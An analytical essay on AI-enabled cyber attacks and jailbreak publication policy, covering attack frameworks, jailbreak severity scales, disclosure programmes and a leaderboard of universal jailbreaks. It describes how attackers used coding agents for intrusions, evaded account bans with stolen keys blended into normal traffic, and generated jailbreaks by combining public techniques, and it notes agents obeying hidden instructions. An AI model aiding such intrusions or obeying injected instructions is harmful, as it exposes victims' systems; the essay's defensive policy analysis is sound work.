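Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, argue that this structure will increasingly distinguish the most dangerous attackers. The three work at Anthropic and analysed 832 accounts the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They compared each attacker's methods with a standard catalogue of hacking techniques and gave each attacker a risk score from 0 to 100. GTG-1002 received the maximum score, although it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers. The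 median number of techniques was 16, and several low-risk attackers used more than 30.

The comparison supports the idea that organising an attack matters more than having a long list of methods. But one exceptional group is weak evidence for a general rule, and GTG-1002 also had state support and included government agencies among its targets. The scoring method could have favoured this conclusion, since it gives more points for interfaces that can automate actions and relies partly on Claude's assessment of an attacker's skill. Guru and colleagues also selected accounts for which they had enough detail, so the 832 accounts may not represent all the attackers Anthropic banned.

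### Successors to Metasploit

HexStrike, CyberStrikeAI and PentAGI are closer successors to Metasploit than garak or PyRIT are. They are free, they attack other people's computers, and they package knowledge that a user would otherwise need. Metasploit saved its users from having to adapt an exploit to a particular system. The newer frameworks also help users find a target's weaknesses, choose a tool and decide what to do once they have access. In terms of the worked example, they can raise both the chance of getting in and r, the chance of completing the rest of the attack.

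The opposing view is that most of this help comes from the model. Many of the scanners and attack tools that the frameworks connect were already free, and having them in one place would not teach beginners to use them. The model helps them choose what to try next. Attackers can also get much of that help without a special framework, since a coding agent can run commands by itself. Four-fifths of the attackers that Guru and colleagues studied had misused Claude Code.

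Several of the most damaging operations in 2026 do not seem to have needed a public framework. Downloading one saves less work when a model can help to write it. Suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used their own tools and often just gave Claude a general goal. In one attack, they went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic also describes Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, who used Claude to help build their own system for attacking organisations and finding new software flaws.

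The model and the framework each affect how useful the other is, so giving each a fixed share of the credit would be misleading. The figures in the table are invented probabilities that a beginner completes an intrusion.

| Model available to the beginner | Without a framework | With a framework | Added by the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% | 1 point |
| One that can do single steps but loses track of long tasks | 5% | 20% | 15 points |
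| One that can organise a long attack by itself | 30% | 35% | 5 points |

In this example, the framework helps most in the middle row, where the model is good enough to use the tools but needs help organising the attack. With a better model, the total danger is greater but the framework adds less. The model adds more than the framework in the other rows, but in the middle row the result depends on which is added first. The weak model adds 4 points without a framework, and the framework then adds 15, but the same model adds 18 points for a beginner who already has the framework.

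GTG-1002 in 2025 probably belonged near the middle row, since it had to build a system to keep its attacks on track and check Claude's mistakes. The ShinyHunters cases suggest that by 2026 some attackers were moving towards the bottom row. Others were still choosing PentAGI, presumably because it saved them time. Together, the cases suggest that the model now supplies most of the uplift and the frameworks make it easier to obtain. Researchers could test this with a trial like the one outlined for jailbreak libraries, using a practice network as the target.

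This dependence on a model gives defenders an advantage, because a provider can close the account that a framework uses. H D Moore could not have disabled a criminal's copy of Metasploit. Anthropic banned GTG-1002's accounts as it found them. The hacktivist got around this control by running the whole month-long campaign on stolen keys, with a tool that switched between them and mixed the attacks with the owners' normal traffic. An attacker can also connect a framework to an open-weight model on a private machine, where there is no provider account to close.

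## What publishers of attack collections hold back

Publishers of attack collections cannot recall copies that people have downloaded, so they have to decide in advance what to leave out. Their choices are imperfect evidence of what they think would help attackers most, because they also have other reasons to withhold material. Some sell the attacks they withhold, and some want to stop developers from training models to pass a known test.

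### Attacks for paying customers

Only six of the 185 probes in the free 0DIN scanner came from Mozilla's bounty programme, and the rest trace back to garak. Mozilla says each of the six worked on AI systems in commercial use "before we closed the loop", presumably meaning before somebody fixed the weakness. It keeps nearly 500 more attacks from the programme for companies that buy its managed service, and those companies receive them before the public does.

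A publisher might hold back new jailbreaks because it thinks they are much more useful to misusers than old ones, or because it wants to sell them, since advance notice of an attack is only worth paying for while other people lack it. Mozilla argues that locking its tools away would make 0DIN slightly stronger and leave the rest of the internet weaker. The same argument applies to the 500 withheld probes, unless releasing them would help attackers more than it would help defenders who can't pay. The price probably deters a curious teenager, but a criminal group posing as a company might manage to buy the probes, and Mozilla mentions no check on customers in its announcement.

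### Withholding questions or withholding jailbreaks

A test of a model's safeguards combines forbidden questions with jailbreaks. Someone who wants to misuse a model already has a question, so the jailbreak is usually more useful to them.

Maple and colleagues withhold the jailbreaks used in the MLCommons benchmark because their rules bar releasing anything that materially reduces the work of exploiting a weakness. They publish each model's overall grade, average results for each type of harm and broad category of attack, and the rules for judging replies, but do not identify the particular attacks within each category. They keep full records for authorised auditors and researchers, and one member organisation has already reviewed the attack code.

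For each type of harm, Maple and colleagues considered the worst realistic outcome, because nobody can take back a published result. They asked how severe and reversible the harm would be, whether the information had any lawful use, and whether attackers mainly lacked information or materials. The last consideration is close to r, the chance that someone with an answer completes the rest of the harm. They were particularly cautious about weapons of mass destruction, where they think specialised knowledge is a major obstacle, and they expect never to publish results for individual models in that category. They were just as careful about child sexual exploitation, but they plan to publish results for individual models later because child-safety experts told them this would help organisations that respond to such abuse.

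The publishers also withhold some material that isn't dangerous. They left out each model's results by type of harm because the automatic judge makes too many mistakes for them to calculate a proper margin of error. They also keep much of the judge's design private to make it harder for developers to train models to score well on it.

Other research groups have made different choices about what to publish. JailbreakBench, an earlier benchmark, requires contributors to publish their attacks so that others can reproduce the results. SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that models ought to refuse, publishes its code but restricts access to the requests. Scale AI's Fortress has more than 1,010 hostile prompts written by experts on subjects such as terrorism and chemical weapons. Scale AI published 500 of them and uses a private set to check that a model has not simply learned the public ones.

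Restricting the questions protects the test more than the public. It could prevent some misuse if an expert's question contains a useful clue, such as which step in a process is hardest. But someone planning a fraud can think of asking about fraud without reading a benchmark. These groups also disagree about the jailbreaks, which JailbreakBench insists on releasing and MLCommons refuses to release. Their rules therefore don't show a professional consensus that published jailbreaks help attackers much.

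### Rating a jailbreak's severity

A publisher who wants to withhold only the dangerous jailbreaks needs a way to recognise them. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a score out of 10:

score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.3 × subjects + 0.3 × fidelity).

0DIN's formula combines the shares of companies, models and forbidden subjects on which a jailbreak works with fidelity, a rating of its output. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that works on three of five companies, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with a fidelity of 80%, scores 6.95. The formula does not include what the attacker could have done without the jailbreak. A jailbreak that made every model repeat information from an encyclopedia could score close to 10 while giving attackers no additional help.

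In July 2026, after the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft scale that starts from uplift. It was developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other cyber defence partners. The scale covers only cyber attacks and has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

Assessors first score the capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. Those tools explicitly include public exploit frameworks, so a jailbreak that only reproduces what Metasploit offers has zero gain. In that case, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, assessors add scores for the range of attacks the jailbreak works for, how easily someone who knows it can turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker can find out about it. They can raise the resulting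 level, for example if the company cannot fix the weakness soon, but not lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover the flaw then would have been serious because no other tool could find it, but the same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner detects it.

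Under this scale, publication can raise a jailbreak's severity rating. A jailbreak scores zero for discoverability if it takes months of specialist work to find or a trusted researcher keeps it confidential, but it gets the maximum once it is in a public library. Including a program to run it might also raise its score for ease of use. But if the jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, neither change affects the rating, so the publisher has no reason to withhold it on these grounds.

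Anthropic has an interest in this approach. If it is right that other public models could find the same flaws as Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5, the jailbreak added no capability, and the government forced the model offline over a jailbreak in the lowest category. A jailbreak of Fable 5 is also rated less severe if a competitor releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, even if Anthropic changes nothing. That is correct as a measure of uplift, but it would be a bad reason for every company to relax its safeguards together.

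Beginners also count for less on this scale than they did in the arguments about Metasploit. Anthropic gives the highest scores for capability gain to jailbreaks that help experts. A jailbreak that let thousands of beginners do what experts already do might score low on gain, even though the total harm could be large, because the scale doesn't include the number of people who might use the jailbreak.

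By 9 November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, had released version 1.0 of its own framework. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the framework closely resembles Anthropic's draft, but nobody has confirmed that Anthropic helped write it. The forum scores each of the framework's four factors from zero to three.

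| | 0DIN's score | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum, version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over existing tools | Not counted | Counted; a zero ends the scoring | Counted; limits the rest of the rating |
| Range | Companies, models and subjects | Different targets and kinds of attack | Unrelated kinds of attack |
| Effort needed to use it | Not counted | Counted | Counted |
| Ease of discovery | Not counted | Counted | Counted |
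| Result | 0 to 10 | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical |

The forum's framework is not yet a working standard. Kumari, in *Explained*, reports that the forum will try it on different jailbreaks and is accepting comments until 21 December. Tom's Hardware adds that the forum advises against relying on it in the meantime. A useful first test would be whether independent assessors give the same jailbreak similar scores. They may find it hard to agree on capability gain, because scoring it requires knowing what every other available tool can do.

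### Telling the company first

Alongside its draft scale, Anthropic opened a programme for researchers to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It runs on HackerOne, a site that collects reports of security flaws for companies. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* says Anthropic was also setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock.

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes the terms of Anthropic's programme as unusually open. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies about it, and publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. Its separate programme for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons offers rewards, but participants need permission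 to disclose even jailbreaks that Anthropic has fixed. OpenAI has similar restrictions.

The difference is hard to justify by risk alone. Nobody should publish a working jailbreak for biological weapons, but a researcher could say that one existed and how long the company took to fix it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect Anthropic made the cyber programme more open because the government had just suspended Anthropic's model. They would like confidentiality agreements to cover full prompts and harmful answers, but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the jailbreak is fixed or a set period has passed.

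Some companies have no proper channel for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude them from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Google argues that such weaknesses need long-term work and that users can report bad answers through its products, but its forms have no place to describe a jailbreak method.

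These failures weaken the argument, based on Swire's model, that a researcher can privately warn the few companies concerned and has little need to publish. A private warning works only if the company reads it and acts on it. The Frontier Model Forum's members agreed in March 2025 to share information about jailbreaks with each other. The Forum's *Progress Update* says this has helped them improve safety, but it gives no example that an outsider could check. The arrangement also does little for a small company that has built its own chatbot on an open-weight model.

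### Rules for exploit code and control of copies

Software security had a similar dispute in March 2021, when attackers were breaking into Microsoft Exchange email servers. Microsoft had released patches, but many organisations had not installed them. A researcher used GitHub, which Microsoft owns, to post code demonstrating the attack, and GitHub removed it within hours. Other researchers accused GitHub of protecting its parent company, since GitHub hosted exploits for many other companies' products.

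GitHub consulted its users and changed its policy that June. The new policy explicitly allows exploit code for research, but forbids using GitHub to directly support an unlawful attack, for example by storing malware there for victims' machines to download. If attackers use a published exploit in this way on a large scale, GitHub may restrict access to it, usually by requiring users to log in. It removes code only as a last resort, and the person who posted the code can appeal.

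GitHub's policy depends far more on how someone is using a file than on what the file could do. A similar rule would hardly ever affect a jailbreak library, because someone misusing it copies a prompt once and sends it to the model without involving GitHub again.

Fortra sets stricter limits on Cobalt Strike, a program that professional testers use to control machines after breaking in. It checks buyers before selling them a licence. Criminals got around these checks by using cracked copies, often of older versions. In March 2023, a US court allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a security group for the health sector, to disrupt the servers that criminals ran with those copies. In June 2024, Britain's National Crime Agency led a week-long international operation that reported 690 internet addresses to service providers, who took 593 of them offline.

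Fortra reported in March 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike seen in use had fallen by 80% in two years. That is a large drop if the count is accurate, but Fortra has a commercial interest in reporting one, and some criminals may have learned to hide their copies better. Others could switch to free alternatives such as Sliver. The figure is therefore good evidence that sustained enforcement can make one program harder to misuse, but much weaker evidence that enforcement prevented break-ins.

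Enforcement worked partly because a Cobalt Strike server has to stay online to control its victims' computers, so investigators can search the internet for it. A saved jailbreak gives them nothing similar to search for. For hosted models, the closest equivalent to taking down a server is closing the account of the person misusing the model, which the provider can do without restricting jailbreak libraries.

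### What open collections give defenders

Open attacks let people test a model without its provider's permission or help. Without them, outsiders have to trust what companies say about their own safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that companies usually compare a new model only with the one before it.

In July 2026 the research non-profit FAR.AI, which Gleave runs, used public jailbreak techniques to compare four leading models. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), it collected more than 60 documented techniques and wrote software to combine them. On each model, it tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen with expert help. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as biological weapons or cyber attacks.

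| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random combinations | From expert-guided combinations | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

FAR.AI tests models for several developers before release, so it benefits from interest in such testing, but the comparison is still much more informative than each company's account of itself. It supports Anthropic's and OpenAI's claims that their safeguards are much stronger than some competitors', at least against known techniques. It also gives Google and xAI a specific standard that two other companies had already met.

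The same results are evidence against the idea that publishing attacks leads developers to fix them. All the techniques were public, yet they still worked on two of the four models. Anthropic and OpenAI may have used public attacks to improve their safeguards, but they could also have relied on private testing. FAR.AI did not investigate why the models differed.

Collections are also useful for regression tests, in which a developer repeats old attacks after an update to check that a repaired weakness has not returned. 0DIN says it tests every model against every attack that has ever worked and counts how many still do. A large provider can run such tests with a private collection, but a small company needs a published one. Without the exact prompts, the company can't tell whether an attack failed because the safeguards improved or because its own version of the attack was badly written.

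None of the publishers discussed here has measured whether open probes lead to faster fixes. Outsiders would need to know how long each company takes to fix reported jailbreaks, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to publish those figures. Individual cases offer little evidence. Anthropic quickly trained a classifier to block Amazon's jailbreak, but it did so after a direct report and a government order. Dreadnode published its attacks on Llama Scout without first coordinating with Meta, and its researcher told Help Net Security that he had not checked whether later versions fixed the weaknesses. In ordinary software, the Cyentia Institute found no sign that early exploit code made organisations install patches sooner.

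A reporting programme could produce better evidence on whether publishing jailbreaks speeds up fixes. It would privately report a set of low-risk jailbreaks to the provider on the same day, publish a random subset immediately, and compare how long the fixes took. If the published ones were fixed no sooner, the case for open probes would rest on testing and independent checks, which are useful even if publication doesn't speed up fixes.

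### What restriction can achieve

Holding back a stale prompt achieves very little, because anyone able to revive it with a few word changes could start from one of the many copies already online. Withholding it mainly hurts small operators whose chatbots may still be vulnerable to it.

Delaying publication of a working universal jailbreak for a strongly protected model can make a large difference, because it gives the provider time to fix the weakness before beginners get the jailbreak. A capable team could still find it independently, so it makes sense to set a deadline for publication instead of keeping the jailbreak secret indefinitely. A delay helps much less when a model is as easy to break as Grok 4.5 was in FAR.AI's test, where about one random combination in 16 was a universal jailbreak. Withholding a particular one would hardly slow down anyone who had the software to try the rest.

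That software is a simple attack generator, and it remains useful after a provider blocks one prompt, so there is reason to be more careful with a new generator than with a new jailbreak. But PyRIT and similar tools are already free, and a programmer with a coding agent may be able to build a copy of a generator from a published description. Restriction can still help if a generator is much better than the public ones and its developer withholds the details that make it better. A provider can also watch for the many forbidden requests that a generator sends, and Anthropic says it combines monitoring with safeguards meant to make universal jailbreaks very hard to find.

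Software security researchers usually warn the vendor before publishing an exploit. For exploits against agents, this works well if the weakness is in a hosted model, because the provider can fix it for everyone. It is harder with open-weight models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon followed hidden instructions 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, compared with 94.3% for NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Nobody has a list of all the businesses running agents on a model like Nemotron, so a researcher can't warn them privately. These businesses can protect themselves by limiting what their agents are allowed to do, and a public description of the weakness may be enough to persuade them to do so. Researchers can withhold the working exploit until businesses have had time to act, although some never will,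 just as some never patch their servers.
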